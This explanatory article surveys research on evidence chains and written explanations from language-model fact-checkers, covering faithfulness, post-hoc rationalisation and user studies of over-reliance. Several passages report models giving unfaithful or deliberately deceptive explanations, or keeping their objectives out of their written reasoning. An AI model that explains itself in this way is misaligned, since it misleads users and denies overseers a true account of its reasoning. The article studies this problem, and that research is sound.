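# Evidence chains and explanations for factuality judgements by language models

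## What an evidence chain is, and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

A language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own, can be used for fact-checking. A user supplies a claim, which is a statement that can be checked as true or false, and the model returns a verdict of true, false, or not enough evidence. A bare verdict gives the user nothing to examine, so developers often require the model to explain it. The explanation may be a short summary, a set of citations, or an evidence chain, which is an explicit list or tree of supporting facts with the steps that lead from them to the verdict. Researchers disagree about whether such explanations help people and models tell true claims from false ones, and about whether the facts in an explanation produced the verdict or the model added them afterwards to justify it.

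### The windmill claim

In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to judge a fact-checking system's output on eight real claims. One claim was that a windmill "could spin until it falls apart" and never generate as much energy as it took to build. The system was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a mid-sized language model that anyone can download. It received the claim with two short documents from the web and returned the verdict "false" with 31% certainty.

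The first document is part of a fact-check of an internet meme. The meme credited Thomas Homer-Dixon, a Canadian author and professor, with the view that windmills never generate as much energy as was used to build them. The fact-checker found that the meme left out part of the passage. According to the omitted part, a badly placed windmill may never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so in three years or less. The second document is a single sentence stating that analysis does not show that making wind turbines uses more energy than the electricity they produce over their working lives.

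The model's written explanation has three numbered points. The claim comes from a misrepresented quotation; windmills on good sites repay their energy quickly, so it is inaccurate that all windmills never do; and the second document confirms that turbines produce more energy than went into them. Warren and colleagues showed this to readers as prose. Laid out as a chain, it has these parts:

| Part | In the windmill case |
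|---|---|
| Claim | A windmill could run until it falls apart and never repay the energy spent on building it |
| Smaller facts | (a) A windmill on a good site can repay its energy in three years or less. (b) A badly placed windmill may never do so. (c) Analysis does not show that manufacturing takes more energy than a turbine produces in its lifetime |
| Source for each fact | First document for (a) and (b); second document for (c) |
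| Inference | From (a) and (c): windmills generally repay their energy, so the claim is wrong |
| Verdict | False |

Fact (b) plays no part in the inference, and if anything it counts against the verdict.

Kotonya and Toni (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Evaluating Explanations in Automated Fact Verification*, formalize this anatomy. They define a deductive explanation as a pair ⟨P, R⟩, where P is a sequence of propositions and R is a relation that links them. In their example, daffodils are perennials (p₁), a perennial lives for at least two years (p₂), and so a daffodil can live for more than two years (p₃). Here R = {(p₁, p₂), (p₂, p₃)}. The definition lets one check that no proposition contradicts the others, that the links do not run in a circle, that every proposition connects to the verdict by some path, and that none is superfluous. These checks cover only the chain's form, so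 a chain of falsehoods can pass all of them.

For cases with evidence on both sides, Kotonya and Toni define a richer form, the argumentative explanation, which has both support and attack relations. Fact (b) would be an attack in the windmill chain. They suggest that explaining a low-confidence verdict may require attacks, and the model's confidence in the windmill verdict is low.

The 31% is a certainty score, which Warren and colleagues derived from the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that the model assigned to "true", "false" and "not enough information". They calculated the entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is zero when one label has all the probability and highest when all three are equally likely, so the score reflects how widely the probabilities were spread. It cannot be the probability of "false", the model's most likely label, because the most likely of three labels must have a probability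 of at least one third.

### Four questions about an explanation

The facts in the windmill explanation mostly match the documents. The one error is that the sentence about good and bad sites appears as a quotation from Homer-Dixon, when it is the fact-checker's summary. The verdict does not depend on this error.

Whether the facts entail the verdict is a separate question. Facts entail a statement if, given those facts, it must be true or people would normally accept it as true. Because the claim says "could", one badly placed windmill that never produces as much energy as went into it is enough to make the claim true as worded, and the first document allows for such windmills. The explanation reaches "false" by replacing the claim with a stronger one about all windmills. Its last point also treats a sentence about what analysis does *not* show as confirmation that turbines produce more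 energy than goes into them. Warren and colleagues count the verdict as correct, which is fair if one reads the claim as a remark about windmills in general. So the verdict may well be right and the facts accurate, even though the inference from the facts to the verdict is faulty. The opposite fault is a valid inference from a false premise. *Entailer* (Tafjord, Dalvi Mishra and Clark, 2022) gives the example of a model's proof that a rabbit has six legs because a rabbit is an animal and animals have six legs.

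A plausible explanation is one that readers find convincing, whether or not it is correct. The windmill explanation is fluent and orderly, and a hurried reader could easily miss the move from "a windmill could" to "all windmills". Other participants saw a different text for the same verdict, meant to explain the model's uncertainty, and it is much less persuasive. One of its points matches the fragment "expended to" with "invested in building". Another presents the headline, which denies that a professor made the statement, as a contradiction of the statement itself. The headline is accurate, but whether the professor made the statement has no bearing on how much energy a windmill produces.

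Yet this clumsier text may more accurately show what went on inside the model. Warren and colleagues produced it with CLUE, a method that finds pairs of text spans that influence the model's certainty, then instructs the model to write about them. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, reports that CLUE improved scores on tests of faithfulness. Human raters also generally liked its explanations, so the awkwardness may be limited to this example.

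An explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what produced the verdict. If it is a justification fitted to a verdict that the model reached in some other way, it is a post-hoc rationalisation. The prompt in the windmill study asked for the verdict first and the explanation second, an order that Sun calls predict-then-explain. The model draws a verdict ŷ from p(ŷ | x), where x is the input, and then an explanation z from p(z | x, ŷ). Since the model writes the verdict before the explanation, the words of the explanation cannot have caused the verdict.

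The *facts* in the explanation may still have influenced the verdict, if they affected the model as it processed the documents. The prompt could also have had an effect, because it contained three worked examples of verdict explanations, all with the verdict "false". If these tilted the model towards "false", the explanation doesn't mention it. The model did return "true" for other claims, so the examples alone cannot have determined the verdict. Every verdict explanation also opens by identifying the parts of the evidence "with the most impact" on the verdict. The researchers standardised that opening for clarity, but it is a causal claim, and for these explanations it was not based on any measurement of influence.

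An explanation written before the answer can still be unfaithful. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training* (2026) describes this problem in synthetic tasks, which do not involve factual claims. A model receives a problem e₁, writes an intermediate step e₂ and then gives an answer. In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on e₂. In skip-step reasoning, the model computes the answer directly from e₁, whatever e₂ contains. When e₂ is correct, both routes produce the same chain and the same answer, so an experimenter can tell them apart only by changing e₂ and checking whether the answer changes too.

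### FEVER and the separation of faithful from plausible

Fact-checking journalists have long published reasons with their rulings, but early datasets for automated fact-checking often left them out. *Explainable Automated Fact-Checking* (Kotonya and Toni, 2020) cites a collection of 12,800 claims from the website PolitiFact that lacked the evidence the site's journalists had used. *FEVER* (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018) was influential in changing this. It released 185,445 claims that annotators had written by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Annotators then labelled each claim as supported, refuted or not enough information, and for the first two labels they also recorded the sentences that justified the choice. A system got credit for "supported" or "refuted" only if it also returned a complete set of the right sentences, while "not enough information" required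 no evidence.

Some of these claims need a chain of evidence. For example, verifying that the Rodney King riots took place in the most populous county in the USA takes two Wikipedia pages, one that places the riots in Los Angeles County and another that identifies that county as the most populous. The annotators also had to be strict about entailment. A sentence describing Shakira as a Colombian singer did not count as refuting the claim "Shakira is Canadian", because a person can hold two citizenships. By that standard, the two windmill documents would hardly refute a claim about what a windmill *could* do.

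Thorne and colleagues' best system chose the right label for 50.91% of claims, but for only 31.87% under the rule that the evidence must also be right. More than a third of its correct labels came without the required evidence. The rule may understate the system's performance, since the ordinary annotators had found only about 72% of the evidence that more thorough annotators found. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) explains that the organisers of the competition that followed had annotators examine evidence that competing systems returned but the original dataset lacked, and used it to extend the test set.

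FEVER's scoring covers the first two of the four questions reasonably well. It does not cover the last, because a system can return the right sentences but base its verdict on something else. This is a real concern, because Schuster and colleagues, cited in Kotonya and Toni's survey, found quirks in FEVER that a model can exploit to score well.

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers often conflated two qualities of explanations. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. The distinction was not new (they trace "faithful" in this sense to 1985), but many papers did not state which quality they were measuring. They give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that the judge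 takes to be the model's real reasoning. An explanation that is convincing but unfaithful may be the worst case, because the judge has no reason to look further.

Jacovi and Goldberg concluded that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters don't know how the model reached its answer. If they did, they would not need the explanation. This conclusion shapes much of the later research. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought strict faithfulness was close to unattainable, because any explanation simplifies, so they asked for measures of how faithful an explanation is. Six years later, Sun still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly and each test relies on its own assumptions.

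### Three meanings of "faithful"

Neighbouring fields use "faithful" differently. In work on summarisation, it means supported by the source text. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), for example, describe invented content as unfaithful to the input document in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. Tafjord and colleagues call a chain faithful when the answer follows from it, and reserve "truthful" for chains that match what the model accepts as true. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) notes that many researchers confuse faithfulness to the input with faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

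The windmill explanation rates differently under each meaning of "faithful". It is largely faithful to its documents, but it is doubtful whether its verdict follows, and nobody knows how well it matches the process inside the model. From here on, "faithful" means only that an explanation matches that process.

### Over-reliance and discrimination

Over-reliance means that the reader of an explanation accepts the model's verdict when it is wrong. Discrimination is the reader's ability to accept right verdicts and reject wrong ones, which is different from accepting more verdicts overall.

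Suppose a model gives 100 verdicts, 80 of them right. A reader who accepts them all makes 80 correct decisions but shows no ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones. A more sceptical reader, who accepts 60 of the 80 right verdicts and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones, makes only 75 correct decisions but is better at telling them apart. Subtracting the percentage of wrong verdicts a reader accepts from the percentage of right verdicts they accept measures this ability. The first reader scores 100 − 100 = 0 points and the second 75 − 25 = 50.

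If a model is usually right, an explanation that merely makes people trust it more will raise their accuracy. Warren and colleagues guarded against this by making half the system's verdicts wrong, so that accepting every verdict would give an accuracy of only 50%. Their participants accepted 73% of the right verdicts and 36% of the wrong ones, a gap of about 38 points.

However, an explanation can help readers tell right outputs from wrong ones without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights words in the input as the supposed reasons for its output. It highlights random content words when the output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Readers would soon learn to distrust outputs that come with highlighted punctuation, and would make better decisions as a result, even though the highlighted text had nothing to do with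 how the system reached its answer.

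## Four views of what an evidence chain is for

Researchers want models to give reasons for different purposes, and an explanation that serves one purpose well may be useless for another. Some want help checking the claim. Others see explanations mainly as persuasion, and therefore as a risk. A third group holds that a chain explains a verdict only if the system calculates the verdict from it. A fourth accepts ordinary written reasons to the extent that tests show they predict or cause the verdict. Many researchers hold parts of more than one view.

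### The chain is for checking

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) tries to explain why explanations so often failed to improve the decisions people made with AI advice. It argues that an explanation helps only so far as it lets the reader verify the answer. In its main example, a model answers that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Given only that answer, a person must either trust it or solve the maze. If the model also draws the route, the person can check whether it crosses a wall, which is much quicker than finding a route.

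They compare this to NP-complete problems, which probably take exponential time to solve but have solutions that are fast to check. One example is colouring the points of a graph with three colours so that no two connected points match. A solver may have to search a huge number of colourings, but anyone can check a proposed colouring by looking at each connection once.

A model with checkable answers can be useful even if it is usually wrong. Suppose that a person working alone solves 80% of a set of problems and a model solves only 10%. The person accepts the model's answer if it passes the check and otherwise solves the problem alone. Together they average 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82% right, more than either would alone. How the model found its answers doesn't affect this result, and Fok and Weld think that faithfulness matters less than verifiability for a single decision. People often reach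 an answer by intuition and construct the argument for it later, and the argument may still prove the answer right. But a list of all the weights in a large linear model would be faithful and still wouldn't help someone decide whether to accept one output.

This view suits simple factual questions. If a model answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. The same highlighting can fail when a model judges whether a film review is positive. The model may call the review positive and highlight its opening praise, although the reviewer ends by calling the film terrible. The highlighted words are accurate, but the reader would have to read the whole review to find the mistake.

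Professional fact-checkers have a similar norm in the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN) code of principles, which came out of consultations among fact-checkers from around the world. In the wording published by Full Fact, a British signatory, readers should be able to verify findings themselves, and signatories give their sources, except in some exceptional cases, in enough detail for readers to replicate the work. Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Formal Methods for Fact-Checking and Information Integrity*, point out that this is a demand for auditability. It does not require that the sources entail the verdict, so a fact-checker could list every source and still reason badly, though readers could then notice.

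This view assumes that checking the displayed evidence settles the claim, which is doubtful. Fok and Weld concede that most tasks don't allow easy verification. Even the maze allows it in only one direction, because a drawn route that runs through a wall doesn't show that there is no other route. Factual claims are similar. As with the windmill claim, one reliable report can prove a "could" claim, but no single report can prove a "never" claim.

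Fok and Weld also consider a maze with three exits, where the question is which exit is nearest. They expect that drawing the route to one exit would not help much, because the reader needs to see the shortest routes to all three. Many disputed claims are similar because their truth depends on how the displayed evidence compares with evidence the model left out. The windmill meme misled readers by omission, so someone could have found its words in the original passage and still come away with the wrong idea.

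Checking also has to be worth the effort. If a model is right 99.999% of the time and the reader 60% of the time, the reader can sensibly accept the model's answers without checking. Fok and Weld therefore object to the usual definition of over-reliance, which counts any acceptance of a wrong verdict as a mistake, even if accepting it was the best policy given what the reader knew. They would reserve the term for readers who defer to a model when they should expect to do better themselves. By that standard, readers have less reason to read the chain as models become more accurate, at least if they care only about the claim at hand.

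### Explanations persuade

The second view is that a model's justification of its own verdict does not corroborate the verdict as a second witness would, because a second witness is unlikely to make the same mistakes as the first. The model writes the justification using the same memory and the same reading of the documents that it used to judge the claim, so errors in the verdict and the justification are correlated. In Tafjord and colleagues' rabbit example, the false premise that animals have six legs produces both the wrong answer and the reason for it.

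Bayes' rule makes the argument more precise. Let C be the event that a reader finds the explanation convincing. Then:

odds that the verdict is right, given C = prior odds × P(C | right) / P(C | wrong)

Suppose that a model is right 80% of the time and that 95% of its right verdicts come with a convincing explanation. If 90% of its wrong verdicts also come with one, a convincing explanation should raise the reader's confidence only from 80% to about 81%. If only 30% of the wrong verdicts do, confidence should rise to about 93%. The persuasion view holds that real models are close to the first case, because they can easily produce fluent prose for any verdict, whereas a polished argument from a person is at least a sign of some work.

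Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, suggest that training on people's preferences makes this worse by polishing the justifications of wrong answers too. They also report that adding outside information helped raters catch errors but rewording a justification did not, as expected from the correlated-error argument.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, add that researchers developed many explanation techniques to get users to trust narrow systems that were reliable but opaque. Language models, by contrast, readily explain themselves in terms that users like, with no guarantee that the answer is correct, so a technique that increases trust may do harm.

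In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that users should not treat reasoning traces as records of how the model found its answer. Traces seem more trustworthy than justifications written afterwards because the model writes them before it answers. In a common form of training, the model receives a problem, writes a trace and then gives an answer. A separate program checks the answer, and training makes traces that ended in right answers more likely. Usually nothing checks the trace. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same point, that training does not require the model's description of itself to be accurate, and that people assume it is because the text is fluent.

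Why, then, do traces improve answers? Kambhampati and colleagues offer a speculative account in which the trace works as an addition to the prompt. For a task T, there may be some added text A such that

P(model solves T, given T + A) > P(model solves T, given T alone)

This inequality can hold even if A makes no sense to a reader. Traces tend to contain human-sounding remarks such as "wait" and "aha" because the model learned from text by people who write that way. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that parts of a trace may correspond to real reasoning, but they object that the match may be accidental. They think users should base their trust on a check of the solution, a view close to Fok and Weld's. They exempt tool calls, such as search queries, because a program outside the model has to be able to process them. A log of what a fact-checking model searched for and retrieved is therefore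 a better record than its commentary, although the log doesn't show how the model used the results.

The correlated-error argument is weaker when the chain contains text that the model did not write. A sentence quoted from a statistics office does not inherit the model's errors, though the choice of that sentence may. An explanation also gives the reader specific errors to look for, because if entailment is strict, a wrong verdict must involve a false fact or a faulty step. In the looser, everyday sense of entailment, missing evidence can also be the cause. Whether readers find these errors is an empirical question. Palod and colleagues report that traces and one-sided justifications made readers accept more answers, whether or not the answers were right. But they deliberately chose readers who could not verify the answers independently, so the result is weaker evidence about readers who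 can open the sources.

As a remedy, they propose having the model argue both for and against its answer. Both arguments come from the same model and may share its errors, but at least they do not both lead the reader toward the same conclusion.

### The verdict must come from the chain

On both views so far, the verdict and the explanation are separate products. One could replace the explanation without changing the verdict, so it is hard to see how the explanation accounts for the verdict. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, object to reasoning traces on these grounds, because nothing guarantees that the steps follow from one another or that the answer follows from the steps.

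Their solution is to have the language model supply only the arguments for and against the claim, and to have a fixed rule calculate the verdict from those arguments. They compare this system to a decision tree, which reaches its output through a series of simple tests. The tests on the path to the output are a faithful explanation because they are the whole process that produced it, so a system of this kind is faithful by construction.

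It is also contestable, because a user who thinks an argument is too strong can reduce its weight, and the rule recalculates the verdict. With an ordinary chatbot, a user can type an objection, but there is no guarantee that it will have the intended effect. Freedman and colleagues think arguments suit many claims better than a breakdown into smaller facts does. Their example is the claim that drinking milk is a good idea when you have a cough. This doesn't divide naturally into parts, but there are arguments for it (it is a traditional remedy) and against it (no scientific study has confirmed it).

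Researchers in this camp disagree about which parts of the system must be transparent. Tafjord and colleagues use a trained model to judge whether each step of a chain holds. Freedman and colleagues object that this model is opaque and so cannot guarantee anything, but a similar objection applies to their own system, because its language model supplies the initial strength of each argument. For the claim that Spain once banned Kepler's works, the model assigned a strength of 85% to the supporting argument and 70% to the opposing one. Readers can follow the arithmetic from these strengths to the verdict, but they can't see how the model arrived at the strengths.

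This leaves room for post-hoc rationalisation at an earlier stage. Suppose an irrelevant detail, such as the name of the person who made the claim, inclines a model towards "false". The model may then write strong arguments against the claim and weak ones for it. The rule will then produce "false", and the chain will show that calculation accurately but not why the arguments were lopsided.

A chain can explain why an answer is right even if it doesn't show how the model reached that answer, so it is too strong to say that such a chain explains nothing. Suppose a solver is asked whether there is a way through a maze and says "yes". A route drawn through the maze explains why that answer is right, though it may have no connection with how the solver reached it. The route doesn't explain why the solver gave that answer. Kekatos and colleagues are mainly concerned with explaining why an answer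 is right. They propose that the evidence should entail the justification, in a form that an independent program can check. A chain could meet that standard whatever process produced it.

### Written reasons are worth having if they pass tests

Most explanations that people see are free-form text, and the fourth view treats their faithfulness as something to measure. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, propose judging an explanation by how well it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease in one patient but not in another who differs only in age. Age evidently made the difference, so a faithful explanation of the first diagnosis should mention it, and a reader should then be better at predicting the model's answer for the second patient.

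*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) distinguishes two ways an explanation can fail this kind of test. It may give the reader no expectation about new inputs, or a wrong one. The windmill explanation does create an expectation. It relies on the sentence about good and bad sites, so deleting that sentence from the document should make the model less certain of "false". If nothing changed, that would count against the explanation.

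Mayne and colleagues found that models' explanations did help with prediction on average, and concluded that people should not discard them. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, start from the opposite default. They argue that reasoning traces are neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability, and that the main danger is misplaced trust. Their 2026 revision sets out four conditions for a faithful trace:

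- **Causal relevance.** Each step matters to the answer. If one can replace a step with its negation and get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
- **Causal dependence.** The answer results from the stated steps. In their example, a model is adding up the sides of a triangle, 5, 12 and 13 cm, and the prompt contains a false hint that the total is 32. If the model copies the 32 into its working without mentioning the hint, the working is not the real reason for the answer.
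- **Completeness.** The trace includes every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- **Soundness.** The reasoning is valid by the normal standards of logic, law or whatever else applies.

Barez and colleagues say that the last condition, soundness, is not strictly required, because a model can itself reason badly, but they also call the four conditions jointly necessary. It seems better to keep soundness separate from the other three. The windmill explanation wrongly generalises from one windmill to all windmills, but it could still be an accurate report of how the model went wrong.

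The two groups also test for different things. A written reason could predict a verdict without causing it, as a falling barometer predicts a storm, if some unmentioned feature of the claim produced both the reason and the verdict. Prediction is enough for a user who wants to anticipate the model's next answer, but a user who wants to correct the verdict by correcting the reason needs a reason that causes the verdict. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) treats predictability as a special case of faithfulness and uses it to measure how useful an explanation is.

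Researchers also disagree about how complete an explanation must be. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) argues that a trace that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because any linear account of a computation spread across a network has to leave things out. Barez and colleagues reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. How much an omission matters depends largely on what is missing. Omitting one of six documents that all support the same fact is reasonable, but an explanation that omits the factor that decided the verdict fails to serve its main purpose.

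The disagreement is narrower than the titles suggest, and Noah Siegel co-wrote both *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* and *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*. Barez and colleagues accept that a trace can be part of an explanation once other methods have validated it. The remaining dispute is over how much validation is enough. Mayne and colleagues' case is weakest where it draws conclusions about a particular explanation from an average, and they acknowledge that an average may not give enough assurance where safety is critical. They also worked mostly with yes-or-no questions about rows of data, such as patient records, and leave open how faithful a model would be if it had an incentive to misreport its reasons.

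People also rationalise, so Barez and colleagues have to justify holding models to a standard that people do not meet. They give three reasons. In critical fields, we can check what people say against documents and other direct evidence. Training can teach a model to keep its objectives out of the text it writes. And we may inspect a model's internal workings, but we may not freely inspect a person's thoughts. The first reason gives some support to Fok and Weld, because readers can check a fact-checking model's claims in the same way when it supplies its sources.

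### What faithfulness adds when readers can check the evidence

Barez and colleagues discuss a medical example that challenges the checking view. A model reaches the right diagnosis by copying the answer from similar cases in its training data, then explains it with textbook knowledge. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can use it to verify the diagnosis. Barez and colleagues object that it may also hide systematic errors that someone could find only by examining how the model actually reached its answers.

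The same thing could happen in fact-checking. A system might return "false" for everything a certain politician says and then find sources to match. When the politician's claims are false, it will give the right verdict and cite accurate sources. A reader who checks ten of these verdicts will find nothing wrong, and will have no warning that the system will also reject the politician's true claims. A faithful explanation would have given the politician's name as the reason for each verdict.

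Fok and Weld can accept this, because they limit their argument to a single isolated decision. They grant that faithful explanations may help users learn what a model is good at, and that explanations are also useful for debugging, audits and legal compliance. Their argument therefore applies to someone who looks up one rumour, but not to a platform that labels thousands of posts. The fact-checkers' code also commits them to applying the same standard to every claim, which no reader can verify from a single article.

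Debugging depends on faithfulness even more directly. Barez and colleagues describe a self-driving car that detects a cyclist but classifies the cyclist as a static sign, while its trace shows no obstacles ahead. Engineers who believe the trace will try to fix the wrong fault. Similarly, if a fact-checking system's trace attributes an error to an outdated document that the model had not used, developers might work on improving the search engine instead of the model.

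Someone contesting a decision also needs to know the actual reason for it. If a model labels their statement false and gives a reason, they can show that the reason is mistaken. But if that reason played no part in the verdict, the model may return "false" again with a new one. Kekatos and colleagues want systems to record which document determined the verdict, what would have changed it, and whether the model would have judged a reworded claim the same way. Even an accurate list of sources does not include this information.

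An auditor can get some of this information without reading any explanation, for example by submitting the same claim under two politicians' names and comparing the verdicts. That works for biases the auditor already suspects, but a faithful explanation could reveal one that nobody had thought to test for. Faithfulness also has some value for a reader with a single claim who checks only part of the evidence and relies on the model for the rest.

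### Where the views make different predictions

Several of these disagreements turn on facts that experiments can establish:

- Do explanations lead readers to reject more wrong verdicts, or just to accept more verdicts of both kinds? The checking view predicts an improvement where the explanation makes verification cheaper. The persuasion view predicts more acceptance across the board.
- Do readers open the sources? If they rarely do, a checkable chain protects them only when someone else does the checking.
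- Did the documents that a model cites affect its verdict, or did it find them afterwards?
- Does the verdict change when an experimenter changes a written reason? If it usually does, free-form reasons deserve more credit than Kambhampati and colleagues give them. It also matters whether the exceptions are random or concentrated in cases where the model has something to hide.
- How much accuracy does a system lose when a fixed rule calculates the verdict, and does the language model slant the facts before the rule is applied?

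## Do readers catch more errors when a verdict comes with a written explanation?

In most of the experiments, readers do not catch more errors when a verdict comes with a written explanation. When the explanation argues for the verdict, readers decide faster and accept more of the model's output, and they miss more of its errors than readers who get passages from the sources. It is less clear whether they also do worse than readers who get only the verdict.

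### Explanations compared with source passages

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowdworkers to judge 20 claims each, half of them true. The claims came from a dataset whose contributors used Wikipedia to write claims meant to fool people, and each took at least two Wikipedia sentences to verify. The crowdworkers were split into five groups of 16. The first group saw only the claims. The second also saw ten Wikipedia paragraphs that a search system had retrieved for each claim. The third saw a short explanation, including a verdict, from GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The fourth saw both the paragraphs and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations side by side, one explaining why the claim was true and the other why it was false.

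GPT-3.5 had the same ten paragraphs to work from, and 78% of its verdicts were right. Readers were right 59% of the time with the claim alone, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also much quicker to use, at about one minute per claim against two and a half for the paragraphs. But the results look very different when split by whether GPT-3.5 was right:

| What readers saw | Readers' accuracy when GPT-3.5 was right | Readers' accuracy when GPT-3.5 was wrong | Gap (points) |
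|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% | 10 |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% | 29 |

The gap measures discrimination as the percentage of right verdicts accepted minus the percentage of wrong verdicts accepted. A reader who judges a claim correctly when the model is wrong has in effect rejected its verdict, so the gap equals readers' accuracy when the model is right plus their accuracy when it is wrong, minus 100. Only the groups that got the ordinary explanation saw a verdict from GPT-3.5. For the other groups, the gap shows how well their own judgements separated GPT-3.5's right verdicts from its wrong ones.

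By this measure the paragraphs were better than the explanation, although overall accuracy was almost the same. People who read the explanation accepted 65% of the wrong verdicts. They often commented that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic. If they had accepted every verdict, they would have been right 78% of the time, which is slightly better than they did.

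Adding the paragraphs to the explanation raised readers' accuracy when the verdict was wrong from 35% to 43%, but this difference was not statistically significant. The readers given both spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, so lack of time does not explain the result.

Each figure for wrong verdicts comes from only about 70 judgements, because each group had 16 people and about one verdict in five was wrong. The claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong were also harder for people, since readers with no help did worse on them than on the other claims.

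When people who had only the explanation rejected a wrong verdict, the reason they gave most often (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 rejected a true, indirectly worded claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation gave a place of death in Massachusetts and a cemetery in New York City. A reader can spot this contradiction without knowing anything about Hughes. There is no such clue when an explanation states a false fact fluently. People who also had the paragraphs relied mostly on those to catch mistakes.

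Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, made a similar comparison with GPT-OSS-20B, a newer, small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Their 162 participants checked facts that the model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. One group had the full article, one had the three paragraphs that best matched the answer's wording, and one had an explanation written by the model. The model's 15 original answers were all correct, so the researchers had it write plausible wrong ones, which made up about 30% of the answers participants saw.

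Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the article, 83.1% with the paragraphs and 80.8% with the explanation, and these differences were not significant. But the groups accepted very different shares of the answers: 71.5%, 64.7% and 86.5%. From these figures one can work out how many wrong answers they accepted. If readers accept a share r of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones, then

acceptance = 0.7r + 0.3w
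accuracy = 0.7r + 0.3(1 − w)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives acceptance − accuracy = 0.6w − 0.3, and so

w = (acceptance − accuracy + 0.3) / 0.6

Readers given the explanation accepted about 60% of the wrong answers (w = (0.865 − 0.808 + 0.3) / 0.6), compared with about 26% for readers given the article and 19% for those given the paragraphs. The acceptance rate was higher for right answers than for wrong ones by about 39 points with the explanation and 65 points with either kind of source text. Irons and colleagues also tested accuracy on the wrong answers directly and found it significantly lower in the explanation group.

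The study's design may exaggerate the effect. The prompt told the model to justify every answer, right or wrong, although it sometimes objected to the wrong ones anyway. But participants were told that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it thought the answer was correct, so they had reason to treat the text as an independent check when it was mostly advocacy. The harm was limited to answers that combined several pieces of information, such as a list of threats or a summary of findings. For single facts, such as a location, accuracy was about the same in all three groups.

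The effect of explanations also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and readers behave as they did in this experiment. Readers with explanations would make 48 mistakes, accepting about 30 of the 50 wrong answers and rejecting about 18 right ones. Readers with the full article would make 100, accepting only 13 wrong answers but rejecting 87 right ones. Explanations would therefore halve the total number of mistakes but let through more than twice as many wrong answers. Accepting every answer unread would produce only 50 mistakes. These figures are only a rough guide to how people would do with the much stronger models of late 2026, because readers would probably reject fewer answers once they noticed that errors were rare, and a better model's errors may be harder to spot.

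### What the reasons add to a bare verdict

Neither experiment had a group that saw the model's verdict without reasons or sources, so the harm could have come from the verdict itself, with the explanation adding little.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) compared verdicts given with and without an explanation. Its 1,192 participants rated either news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw feedback from an AI system and could then revise their ratings. Half saw only a label, "true" or "false", and the other half saw the label with a reason written by GPT-3, a model from before ChatGPT. About half of the feedback was deliberately wrong.

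A wrong label on its own raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these shifts by 0.32 and 0.72 points. Most of the harm came from the label, but the explanation made it more than 40% worse. These figures measure only the harm done when the system is wrong, not any benefit from explanations that strengthen the effect of correct labels.

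The title makes the bolder claim that deceptive explanations are more convincing than honest ones. Deceptive explanations did change people's ratings more, by 0.29 points for false headlines and 0.40 for true ones. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the difference may have a simpler cause. Someone who already thinks a headline is false has little room to change their rating when an honest explanation agrees with them, but a lot when a deceptive one disagrees.

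Readers responded to the quality of the reasoning. They believed a false headline 0.35 points less when the deceptive explanation did not strictly entail the label than when it did, though there was no significant effect for true headlines. This fits the comments in Si and colleagues' experiment, where readers could sometimes see that the reasons did not support the verdict. Reflective thinking, as measured by a short test, did not help. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, slightly more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

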